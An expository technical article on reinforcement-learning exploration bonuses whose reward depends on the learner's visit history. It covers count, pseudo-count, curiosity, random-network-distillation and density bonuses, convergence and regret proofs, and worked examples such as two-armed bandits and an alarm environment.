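# Rewards That Depend on the Learner's Own Data History

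## How a reward comes to depend on the learner's past

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In the textbook version, the rule for giving out reward never changes. Many working systems add a second reward that shrinks as a place becomes familiar, or that depends on a continually updated model of where the agent tends to go. The same action in the same situation then brings a different reward at different points in training. Designers usually add this second reward to encourage exploration. As Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) argue in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, the reward for finishing a task can be so rare that an agent that relies on finding it by chance will probably fail in all but the simplest environments.

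### The standard setting

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

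A policy at work produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ The return is their discounted sum,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that $\pi$ earns on average from state $s$. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and in a finite MDP with a fixed reward at least one optimal policy looks only at the current state.

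Occupancy is the share of time that a policy spends in each state. For episodes (separate attempts at the task, each from a fresh start) of $T$ steps, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, write it as

$$\rho_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}(s_t = s)\right].$$

If the reward is a fixed function $r(s)$ of the state, the average reward per step is $\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\, r(s)$. The policy affects this sum only through its occupancy $\rho_\pi$.

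### Adding a bonus state

The task reward defines what the designer wants done. A bonus, often called an intrinsic reward, goes on top of it. A history-dependent reward is one whose value for the same state and action changes with the data the learner has already gathered. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, make that dependence visible in the notation. With a task reward present, their scheme reads

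$$R(s,a,s' \mid \phi_t) = R_{\text{task}}(s,a,s') + B(s,a,s' \mid \phi_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = U(\phi_t, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the bonus state, the stored quantity that fixes the current reward, and $U$ is the rule that updates it.

As an example, an agent moves between three rooms in a row, A, B and C, with doors between neighbours and no task reward. The bonus state is a table of visit counts. Each arrival adds one to the room's count and gives the agent a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the updated count (using the old count would mean dividing by zero on a first visit). The agent starts in A, which counts as a visit.

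| Step | Move | Counts before (A, B, C) | Bonus | Counts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | 1, 0, 0 | 1/√1 = 1.000 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | B to A | 1, 1, 0 | 1/√2 = 0.707 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | A to B | 2, 1, 0 | 1/√2 = 0.707 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 4 | B to C | 2, 2, 0 | 1/√1 = 1.000 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 5 | C to B | 2, 2, 1 | 1/√3 = 0.577 | 2, 3, 1 |

In steps 1 and 3, the agent leaves the same room by the same door and enters the same next room. The reward is 1 in step 1 and 0.707 in step 3, so it cannot be a function of state, action and next state alone.

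The undiscounted total is 3.99, and any other route from A to the same final counts would have earned the same. Since $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \cdots + 1/\sqrt{N}$ grows roughly like $2\sqrt{N}$, a long run earns most by spreading its visits evenly, which is why the bonus promotes exploration. Over an endless run, however, the total is infinite and the average per step is zero whatever the agent does, so all policies tie on both measures. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a small environment in which the agent chooses once, at startup, between learning whether an alarm will ever ring and keeping a random display switched on. For any finite horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the informative option, because the display keeps producing a variety of symbols to count.

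### The main families of bonus

The square root in count-based bonuses comes from statistics. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, recall that uncertainty about an action's reward and consequences shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tries, $N(s,a)$. A bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ therefore shrinks at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty. The constant $\beta$ sets the bonus's weight against the task reward. Other designers use $1/N$, or give a bonus of 1 for a first visit and nothing afterwards.

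Counting breaks down when exact states rarely repeat, as with camera images, because nearly every count is then zero. Bellemare and colleagues' answer is the pseudo-count. A density model, which assigns a probability to each possible state, trains on the states seen so far. Let $\rho_n(s)$ be its probability for $s$ after $n$ observations and $\rho'_n(s)$ its probability after one further sighting of $s$. They look for a count $\hat N$ and a total $\hat n$ that would explain the rise:

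$$\rho_n(s) = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho'_n(s) = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat N_n(s) = \frac{\rho_n(s)\,(1-\rho'_n(s))}{\rho'_n(s)-\rho_n(s)}.$$

In the three rooms, B accounts for 3 of the 6 visits, so a model whose probabilities are the observed frequencies has $\rho = 3/6$ and $\rho' = 4/7$, and the formula gives exactly 3. With a model that generalises between similar images, a state the learner has never seen can have a positive pseudo-count. In a trial on the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken had reached the far side of the road 1,285 times, the pseudo-counts rose roughly in line with the true counts but were only a fraction of their size. The bonus in Bellemare and colleagues' Atari experiments was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$. Here $\phi$ consists of the density model's parameters.

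A different family pays for prediction error. In the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues, one network learns features $\psi$ of the image by guessing which action led from one frame to the next. A second network predicts the next frame's features, $\hat\psi(s_{t+1})$, from the current features and the action. The bonus is the size of the miss,

$$B = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\psi(s_{t+1}) - \psi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

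with $\eta$ a scaling constant, and $\phi$ is the weights of both networks. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, simplify the prediction problem. They freeze a randomly initialised network $f$ and train a second network $\hat f$ to copy its output on whatever the agent observes, with bonus $\lVert \hat f(s) - f(s)\rVert^2$. The copy is good where data are plentiful and poor elsewhere. Their $\phi$ holds more than the weights of $\hat f$, because they also divide the bonus by a running estimate of its spread and rescale observations by running averages.

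Prediction error does not always fall with experience. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next frame can get stuck watching television static, which no amount of data makes predictable. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this problem to bonuses that do not distinguish noise from ignorance that more data could reduce. Pathak and colleagues try to avoid it by learning features that ignore whatever the agent cannot influence, while Burda and colleagues try to avoid it by giving the predictor a target with no randomness.

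Elliptical bonuses extend counting to continuous features. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, accumulate a matrix from the features of the states already visited in the episode and measure how far the new state lies in directions that the matrix has seldom recorded:

$$B = \psi(s_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\, \psi(s_t), \qquad C_{t-1} = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \psi(s_i)\psi(s_i)^\top + \lambda I.$$

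The term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible. If each state has its own coordinate in $\psi$, then $C$ is a diagonal matrix of visit counts, and the bonus for a state visited $N$ times is effectively an inverse count, $1/(N+\lambda)$. Creus Castanyer and colleagues treat $C$ as the only part of this reward that changes, but $\psi$ also changes, because the algorithm keeps training it after every episode.

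The last family uses a model $p_\phi$ fitted to the distribution of states itself. The reward is $-\log p_\phi(s')$, which is large when $s'$ is improbable under the model. With a Gaussian model, $\phi$ is a mean and a variance. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) uses the opposite sign, $\log p_\phi(s')$, to train agents that seek familiar states, such as a simulated humanoid that must stay upright while objects hit it.

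Unlike count bonuses, these rewards depend on the proportion of visits to each state rather than the number. After the five steps above, visits to A, B and C are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1, so a frequency model would give a reward of $\ln 6 = 1.79$ for C and $\ln 2 = 0.69$ for B. If the agent runs a hundred times longer in the same proportions, those rewards stay the same, while the count bonuses shrink to about a tenth. A density bonus therefore doesn't shrink just because visits accumulate, but it does change with the policy. Lee and colleagues observe that maximising a reward containing $-\log \rho_\pi(s)$ is not an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the reward depends on the policy being trained.

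### Changes in the world, the input and the rule

A reward can change during training without depending on the learner's history. The world may change, as when a price rises or the designer switches the agent to a new task. A fixed rule may also receive a changing input. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) gives the example of a shaping term that depends on the current step of a plan, so the reward varies as the plan advances. Bahrpeyma distinguishes both cases from parametric revision, in which accumulated information changes the rule's parameters, $\theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, \mathcal{I}_{k+1})$, where $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available at each update.

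A rough test is to drop a second, untrained learner into the same world, at the same moment and the same step of the plan, and have it take the same action. Under a price change or a plan-dependent rule, both learners receive the same reward. Under a count bonus the newcomer earns more, because its table is empty. (A bonus weight that falls on a preset timetable passes the test too, so it depends on the clock and not on the data.)

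The boundary depends on how the state is described. If the state includes the visit counts, $1/\sqrt{N}$ becomes a fixed rule with a changing input. Bahrpeyma classifies changing curiosity bonuses as revision, while Creus Castanyer and colleagues turn them into fixed functions by expanding the state in this way. The two positions are compatible, since they differ in whether the agent's observation includes $\phi$.

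### Bonus states that reset and bonus states that last

Some designs reset $\phi$ at the start of every episode, and others keep it for the whole of training. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compares the two in a game where the agent crosses six rooms with lava for walls. With one map throughout, a bonus based on lifelong counts of positions gave an average reward of 0.99, and one based on episodic counts gave 0.83. With ten maps in rotation, the lifelong bonus gave 0.02 and the episodic bonus 0.78, because lifelong counts discourage the agent from visiting a position on one map if it has already visited the same position on another. The lifelong bonus did better where the agent must rule out dead ends over many attempts. In a fixed network of corridors it scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10, because an agent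 whose counts reset earns as much for returning to a dead end in a later episode as for trying a new corridor. Lifelong counts can still work with many maps. The lifelong bonus scored 0.99 on maps that never repeated when it counted the game's text messages, which recur from map to map, instead of positions.

Some designs use data from both the current episode and earlier ones. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) multiplies an episodic pseudo-count bonus by a lifelong novelty factor limited to between 1 and 5. The lifelong factor fades to 1 but the episodic part never vanishes, so the bonus keeps steering the exploring policy throughout training. Berseth and colleagues reset their density model each episode, but for images they train its encoder across episodes. They concede that this makes the objective somewhat non-stationary and could in theory disrupt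 convergence.

### Why proofs want a fixed reward, and what hiding φ does

Standard convergence proofs work by closing in on a fixed target. Start with any guess $V$ at the optimal values and replace it, in every state, by

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

With $R$ fixed, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses approach a single set of correct values. Sample-based methods such as Q-learning carry out a noisy version of this sweep, and their proofs rely on the same correct values. If $R$ drifts, the correct values drift too, and a change of at most $\varepsilon$ in the reward can move them by as much as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is 100, so a bonus that falls by 0.01 everywhere can shift the values by 1. If a bonus fades to zero, the correct values eventually settle, and the proofs for fading bonuses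 use this fact.

The other difficulty is that the agent may not observe the counts that determine its reward. Suppose it stands in room B with counts (1, 1, 0). The door to C pays 1 and the door to A pays 0.707. After five trips from B to C and back, the counts are (1, 6, 5), and the door to C pays 0.408 while the door to A still pays 0.707. The door with the higher immediate reward has changed, but an agent that observes only the room must choose each door with the same probability both times. This is a partially observed MDP (POMDP), a problem in which the agent's observations leave out something that governs the rewards or transitions. In a POMDP, there may be no optimal policy that uses only the current observation, so the best policy may need memory. Even where an agent without memory performs well, its value estimates may be biased, a limitation that *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal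 Distance* (2025) acknowledges for its own bonus.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues responded by giving the agent its latest bonus as an input and a memory of the episode. A more direct remedy is to include $\phi$ in the agent's input. The reward is then a fixed function again, now of the augmented state $(s,\phi)$, provided that $\phi$ contains everything the bonus uses and that each update needs only the latest transition. Berseth and colleagues built their agents this way, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues extended the idea to counts and elliptical bonuses and tested it in controlled experiments.

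Adding the learner's history to the state is easy when that history is three counts, but harder when it is the weights of a prediction network, which can number in the millions. Lifelong counts also conflict with the usual proofs for table-based learning, which require the learner to visit every state repeatedly. The sum of the counts rises at every step, so the learner never visits the same augmented state twice. Episodic counts avoid this problem because they reset to zero at the start of each episode.

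### Four questions

Let $\pi_k$ be the policy after the $k$-th update. The last policy, $\pi_K$, is the policy when training stops. The averaged policy picks one of $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends. We can then ask four questions about any history-dependent reward.

1. Does learning converge? Visit counts grow forever, so the thing to check is whether the policies $\pi_k$, and the rewards that $\phi$ implies, approach limits. If the last policy keeps moving, the occupancy of the averaged policy may still settle.

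2. Is the final objective still the one the designer wanted? Researchers typically train on task reward plus bonus and measure performance on task reward alone. The quantity of interest is the gap, in expected task return, between $\pi_K$ and the best available policy.

3. Do two runs end alike? Hold the environment, the algorithm and its settings fixed and change only the seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. A chance move early on alters $\phi$, which alters the reward and so the data that the agent gathers next. Runs can agree in task return and still differ in occupancy, so both need comparing.

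4. Does any fixed goal describe the trained agent? Formally, is there a Markov reward, a fixed function of state, action and next state, for which $\pi_K$ is optimal? A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so a useful answer must also exclude most other behaviour. The choice of state matters here as well: an agent that observes its own visit counts may fit a fixed reward over augmented states and none over the environment's states alone.

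## Proofs for bonuses that fade as visits accumulate

The most firmly established results on history-dependent rewards concern problems small enough to represent in a table, with a bonus that falls as visits accumulate. The smallest such problem has one state and two actions, and it already contains most of the difficulty. Rewards computed from occupancy may not fade, and they require different proofs.

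### Two arms

A slot machine has two arms that pay 0.6 and 0.5 per pull on average. An agent pulls each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the higher score. An arm's score is its mean payoff plus a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm.

If the agent knows both means, the bonus leads it to pull the worse arm at most 100 times. The better arm always scores more than 0.6, and the worse arm can beat that only while $0.5 + 1/\sqrt{n} > 0.6$, or $n < 100$, where $n is the number of times the worse arm has been pulled. The worse arm gets about 22 of the first 100 pulls, 57 of the first 1,000 and 98 of the first million.

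An agent that has to estimate the means can settle permanently on the worse arm. Suppose the better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while the worse arm always gives 0.5. If the first four pulls of the better arm all give 0, its estimated mean is 0 and its bonus is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. The worse arm scores $0.5 + 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is always higher, so the agent never pulls the better arm again. Four failures in a row have probability $0.4^4$, or 2.56%, and other unlucky sequences make the total probability of this outcome slightly higher.

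A vanishing bonus does not by itself guarantee the right final policy. In the unlucky run, the bonus on the arm the agent keeps pulling fades to zero as intended, yet the agent still ends on the wrong arm. The bonus on the neglected arm stays at 0.5 forever, because a count-based bonus shrinks only when the agent pulls that arm.

A larger bonus makes this failure rarer. With $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ the opening run of failures has to last $4\beta^2$ pulls, so at $\beta = 2$ its probability drops to about 4 in 10 million. But for any fixed $\beta$ it stays above zero. The classic remedy is to let the bonus grow slowly with the total number of pulls $t$. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, give this rule, known as the upper confidence bound or UCB, as

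$$\text{score} = \text{estimated mean} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n}}.$$

A neglected arm's $n$ stays fixed while $\log t$ keeps rising, so its score eventually exceeds the other arm's and the agent tries it again. This is also true of the worse arm, so the agent never strictly settles on one arm. With known means, the worse arm would now get about 2,500 of the first million pulls instead of 98, though its share of the pulls still tends to zero.

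### Limiting the number of bad steps

With more than one state, an early error can also keep the agent away from whole regions of the environment. One way to define success is to count bad steps. Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's policy at step $t$ and $s_t$ its state. The step is bad if

$$V^{\pi_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \varepsilon,$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value under the task reward. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of bad steps in an endless run stays below a polynomial in the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The computation per step must also stay below such a polynomial.

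The definition doesn't limit when the bad steps happen. An agent may behave well for a million steps, enter an unfamiliar part of the environment, and start making mistakes again. The definition is also lenient about irreversible choices. After an agent goes through a one-way door, it is judged against the best it can still do on the other side.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a simple count-based bonus meets this standard. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), keeps the average reward $\hat R(s,a)$ and the observed transition frequencies $\hat T(s' \mid s,a)$ for each state-action pair. It then solves

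$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

and takes the action with the highest $\tilde Q$. The algorithm uses only the first $m$ experiences of each pair and ignores the rest, so $n(s,a)$ stops at $m$.

The proof rests on optimism. Strehl and Littman set

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SAm/\delta)}{2}},$$

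which is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$, $\tilde Q$ never falls below the true optimal value of any action. They then call a pair "known" once the agent has tried it $m$ times, and choose $m$ so that the model is accurate on known pairs. At any moment, either the agent's current plan has a real chance of reaching an unknown pair soon, or it does not. If it does not, the plan is worth nearly what the model predicts, and the model's prediction is at least the optimal value, so the plan is near-optimal. If it does, the agent is likely to learn something. There are only $SA$ pairs to learn about and each takes $m$ tries, so this can go on for only so long.

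Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of bad steps is at most of order

$$\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}.$$

For 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 200 billion, while the best lower bound known to Strehl and Littman is about 2,000. The guarantee covers the worst case and is a poor estimate of actual learning time. In their experiments, computation time aside, the algorithm did better with $m$ very large or infinite, although the proof needs the cap.

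The cap affects the answers to the first two of the four questions because the bonus stops at $\beta/\sqrt{m}$ instead of reaching zero. Strehl and Littman choose $m$ so that this remaining bonus changes no value by more than $\varepsilon/4$. The model can change at most $SAm$ times, so the reward eventually stops changing and the policy can settle. With high probability, the settled policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in every state that the agent keeps returning to. The cap also makes a constant $\beta$ sufficient, because the $\ln m$ inside $\beta$ has to cover only $m$ successive estimates for each state-action pair. The UCB rule has no such cap, and its $\log t$ term covers the unlimited number of estimates that could be wrong.

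### Bonuses that fade faster

The slow decay of $1/\sqrt{n}$ means a lot of exploration. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, study a greedier bonus and measure it against a different standard. A Bayesian agent holds a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. It picks the policy with the highest expected reward over the next $H$ steps, taking into account what it will learn on the way. Computing that policy exactly is usually infeasible. Their algorithm, the Bayesian exploration bonus, plans with the average of the agent's current beliefs and adds

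$$\frac{\beta}{1+n(s,a)},$$

where $n$ includes imaginary observations that stand for the agent's prior beliefs.

With $\beta = 2H^2$, the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayesian policy on all but about $SAH^6/\varepsilon^2$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof again uses optimism, but relative to the Bayesian policy. One more observation of a pair shifts the predicted probabilities of its outcomes by at most $2/(1+n)$ in total. The benefit of further learning therefore shrinks like $1/n$, and a bonus that shrinks at the same rate can stay at least as large as that benefit.

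However, the Bayesian policy may itself stop trying the better arm, and it is right to do so when further tests are unlikely to recover the reward they sacrifice within $H$ steps. Kolter and Ng show that algorithms with fast-fading bonuses cannot avoid this in every environment. For any algorithm whose bonus is at most $\beta/n^p$ with $p > 1/2$, there is an environment in which, with probability greater than 0.15, the agent falls short of the optimum by more than some fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps, so the algorithm is not PAC-MDP.

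Their proof uses a two-armed machine in which one arm pays at random and the other pays a known amount slightly below the first arm's mean. The average of $n$ random payoffs typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For any $\beta$, the bonus $\beta/n^p$ becomes much smaller than this error once $n is large enough. One can then set the known amount so close to the random arm's mean that an error of this size makes the worse arm look better. A larger $\beta$ only requires a smaller gap between the arms.

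In the earlier example with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, if the bonus is $1/n$, the agent abandons the better arm as soon as that arm's failures outnumber its successes by two, which happens at some point with probability 4/9. If the bonus is instead 1 for an untried arm and 0 afterwards, the agent abandons the better arm as soon as failures outnumber successes by one, and the probability rises to 2/3, provided the agent breaks ties at random.

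| Bonus | Most pulls of the worse arm (means known) | Chance of abandoning the better arm (means estimated) | Total paid over 100 visits | Total paid over 1,000,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 100 | at least 2.56% | 18.6 | 1,998.5 |
| $1/n$ | 10 | about 44% | 5.2 | 14.4 |
| First visit only | 1 | about 67% | 1 | 1 |

Bonuses that fade faster waste fewer pulls when the estimates are good, but they fail more often when the estimates are bad. Whether faster fading is better depends on how long the agent would keep acting on a mistake.

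### Limiting the total loss

PAC-MDP lets an agent fall short by $\varepsilon$ forever. A different measure, regret, adds up every shortfall, however small. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each,

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V^*(s_1^k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\right],$$

where $s_1^k$ is the starting state of episode $k$ and $\pi_k$ the policy the agent uses in it. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

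Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, prove such a bound for Q-learning, which stores value estimates and never builds a model of the environment. Every estimate starts at $H$, the highest possible return when each reward lies between 0 and 1. On the $n$-th visit to a state-action pair at step $h$ of an episode, the update is

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_n)\,Q_h(s,a) + \alpha_n\left[r_h(s,a) + V_{h+1}(s') + b_n\right],$$

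with bonus $b_n = c\sqrt{H^3\iota/n}$. Here $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor that includes the planned length of the run and the permitted failure probability. With high probability, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{H^5SAK\iota}$. A more elaborate bonus, which uses the observed variance of the next state's value, removes a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ from the leading term. No algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

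Exploring by occasional random actions can be far worse than exploring with bonuses. Jin and colleagues recall an environment that works like a combination lock, rewarding the agent only after $H/2$ correct choices in a row. If Q-learning explores this way and starts with estimates of zero, its estimates don't change until it finds the combination. With two actions and $H = 40$, the chance of finding it is at most about one in a million per episode.

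The learning rate $\alpha_n$ matters as much as the bonus. Each target in square brackets contains the bonus and the next step's value estimate as they stood at the time, so old targets reflect an old, more generous reward. The textbook choice $\alpha_n = 1/n$ gives every past target equal weight, including the outdated ones. Jin and colleagues use

$$\alpha_n = \frac{H+1}{H+n}$$

instead. With $H = 10$ and 1,000 visits, this puts about 68% of the weight on the last 100 targets and about 0.05% on the first 500, which under $1/n$ would have carried half. A rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ forgets faster still, but then the estimate rests on too few samples and becomes noisy.

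The same choice limits how much errors compound. An overestimate at one step of the episode feeds into the estimates for the step before. Jin and colleagues add up all its later effects and find that it grows by a factor of $1 + 1/H$ for each step it travels back. Over $H$ steps, the total growth is at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is less than 2.72. With $1/n$, the sum of later effects has no upper limit, and compounding it over $H$ steps leads to bounds exponential in $H$.

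The rest of the proof adds up the bonuses. Because the estimates are optimistic, regret is at most the total overestimate, and the main part of that comes from bonuses. A state-action pair with $N$ visits contributes at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. The sum over all pairs is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly, which gives the $\sqrt{SAK}$ in the bound.

A regret bound allows a number of terrible policies that grows like $\sqrt{K}$, and the last policy, which practitioners usually deploy, may be one of them. Jin and colleagues can instead guarantee that a policy picked at random from all of training has, with probability at least 2/3, a shortfall of at most three times the average. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) takes the same step for a related algorithm, using the averaged policy, whose expected shortfall is exactly regret divided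 by $K$. Bringing that shortfall below $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With $H = 10$, 10 states and 2 actions, a shortfall of 1 out of a possible 10 takes about 2 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### The bonus as an objective in its own right

In all these proofs, the bonus is an error bar on an estimate of the task return, and the task return alone defines success. Many exploration methods instead treat the bonus as a reward in its own right, sometimes with no task reward at all. The behaviour that maximises this reward then depends on how the method sums the bonuses.

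Over an endless run without discounting, all policies tie under a $1/n$ bonus, as they do under $1/\sqrt{n}$. A first-visit bonus adds up to a finite total, equal to the number of distinct states the agent finds, but the total is the same whether the agent finds them in a hundred steps or a billion.

A discount factor breaks the tie and also determines how far the agent will travel for novelty. Suppose an agent can either enter one new room and stay there, collecting $1/\sqrt{n}$ at each step, or walk $d$ steps through familiar rooms with almost no bonus to reach an endless row of new rooms that give a bonus of 1 each. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth about 4.5 and the journey $10 \times 0.9^d$, so the agent sets out only if $d$ is 7 or less. With the same bonus formula at $\gamma = 0.99$, staying is worth about 16.4 and the journey $100 \times 0.99^d$, so the agent will walk up to 179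 steps.

### The alarm environment

Viteri and colleagues ask whether the policies that maximise a bonus also learn the most. In their alarm environment, the alarm may ring once, at an unknown tick, or never. Every observation is one of four labels, 0 to 3. At startup the agent permanently chooses either to inspect or to play. If it inspects, it receives a label that combines an irrelevant coin flip with information revealing whether the alarm will ever ring. If it plays, it receives a random label that reveals nothing.

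After that, display observations alternate with alarm observations. In inspection mode the display is off and always gives 0. In play mode the agent picks one of two pairs of labels, {0, 1} or {2, 3}, and a coin flip decides which label in that pair appears. In both modes, the alarm observation is 1 at the tick when the alarm rings and 0 otherwise.

Viteri and colleagues compare what two policies learn by asking whether a randomised procedure can turn the records of one into records distributed like those of the other, whichever world is actual. An agent that inspected can produce records distributed like those from playing. The rule behind the display is public, so the agent can generate the display's output itself and copy in its alarm observations. An agent that played cannot recover the answer that inspection would have given, because after any finite silence the alarm might still sound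 later or might never sound. In the worst case, its guess is no better than a coin flip. Inspection is therefore strictly more informative than play.

The count bonus gives $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for a label that has appeared $N$ times before, and it favours play over inspection. An agent that inspects ever sees at most two labels other than 0, one at startup and one if the alarm rings. Its total over $H$ steps is therefore at most $2\sqrt{H} + 2$, whatever it does later. An agent that always presses the button for {2, 3} earns at least $2\sqrt{2H-4} - 4$, which is larger for every $H \ge 64$, so every policy that maximises the bonus over such a horizon skips inspection. At $H = 10{,}000$, the player earns about 337 on average and the inspector at most 202.

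Viteri and colleagues point out that the threshold of 64 serves only to simplify the algebra. Under their prior, which gives even odds that the alarm ever rings, playing already earns more than inspecting at $H = 2$. A player can always choose a pair of labels it has not yet seen and earn 2, while an inspector earns 1.93 on average.

The preference disappears without a finite horizon. Any sequence of $H$ observations earns between $\sqrt{H}$ and $4\sqrt{H}$, so all policies, including inspection, tie for optimal on both the undiscounted total and the long-run average.

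An information-gain bonus, which rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about the world, does better here. It favours inspection at every finite horizon and every discount factor below 1. But its undiscounted total over an infinite horizon is two bits for every policy, because an agent that watches for long enough becomes almost certain anyway, so the preference for inspection again disappears in the limit.

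Some rewards for changing one's beliefs can favor the option that reveals less. Viteri and colleagues give an example with 16 equally likely worlds, which correspond to four unknown bits. One option reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. If the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first option earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, because each halving of the possibilities adds 1. Rewarding the information gained ranks the first option higher, by four bits to three.

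These results describe exact maximisers, and Viteri and colleagues state that they make no claim about training. A learning algorithm may never find the maximising policy. It may also try inspection in an early episode, which would give it training data that its final policy would never collect. The results do not conflict with the proofs for MBIE-EB and Q-learning, because those proofs concern performance on a task reward, which the alarm environment lacks. Q-learning with restarts can also repeat the startup choice in each episode, whereas the alarm agent makes it once. The results apply most directly to systems that train on the bonus alone, or that give it enough weight to override the task reward. If there is a task reward, designers can try to correct the bonus so that it leaves the task's optimal policies unchanged.

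### Freezing the bonus for a window of training

Creus Castanyer and colleagues made the reward stationary by adding the bonus state to the agent's input. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, instead keep the bonus state fixed within windows of training and update everything that defines the reward only at the boundaries. Their reward combines a novelty term, which falls as $1/N$ for large visit counts $N$, with a penalty for actions whose outcomes are unpredictable. The method waives the penalty where enough novelty lies a few steps ahead.

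Within a window, the reward is a fixed, bounded function of state and action, so the standard convergence argument for fixed rewards applies. Furutanpey and Dustdar also derive an explicit upper bound on the agent's learning targets. They further conclude that the estimated reward approaches the defined reward as data accumulate, and that novelty vanishes once the agent has covered its surroundings, leaving only the penalty. Both of these results depend on assumptions that they do not establish for their system.

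Much less is certain across windows. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that a refresh may shift the reward even when the environment has not changed. They do not prove that the correct values of successive windows approach a limit, or that a learner gets close to one window's correct values before the next refresh.

Part of this gap is easy to close for a plain count bonus. Counts never decrease, so each pair's frozen bonus never increases from one window to the next and must approach a limit. In a finite environment, the correct values then approach a limit as well. But the limiting reward still includes a bonus for every pair that the agent stopped trying, as with the neglected arm, and estimation errors can persist. The argument does not extend to the unpredictability penalty, which depends on trained networks and can rise or fall.

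Freezing the counts also changes which behaviour the bonus rewards. In the three rooms in a row, after two visits to A, three to B and one to C, the bonus for the next arrival is 0.577 at A, 0.5 at B and 0.707 at C. If these bonuses stay fixed for a long window, the best plan is to shuttle between B and C until the window ends. With live counts, the bonus at C would soon shrink, and the agent would do better to spread its visits. A short window limits this distortion but gives the learner less time with a stable target.

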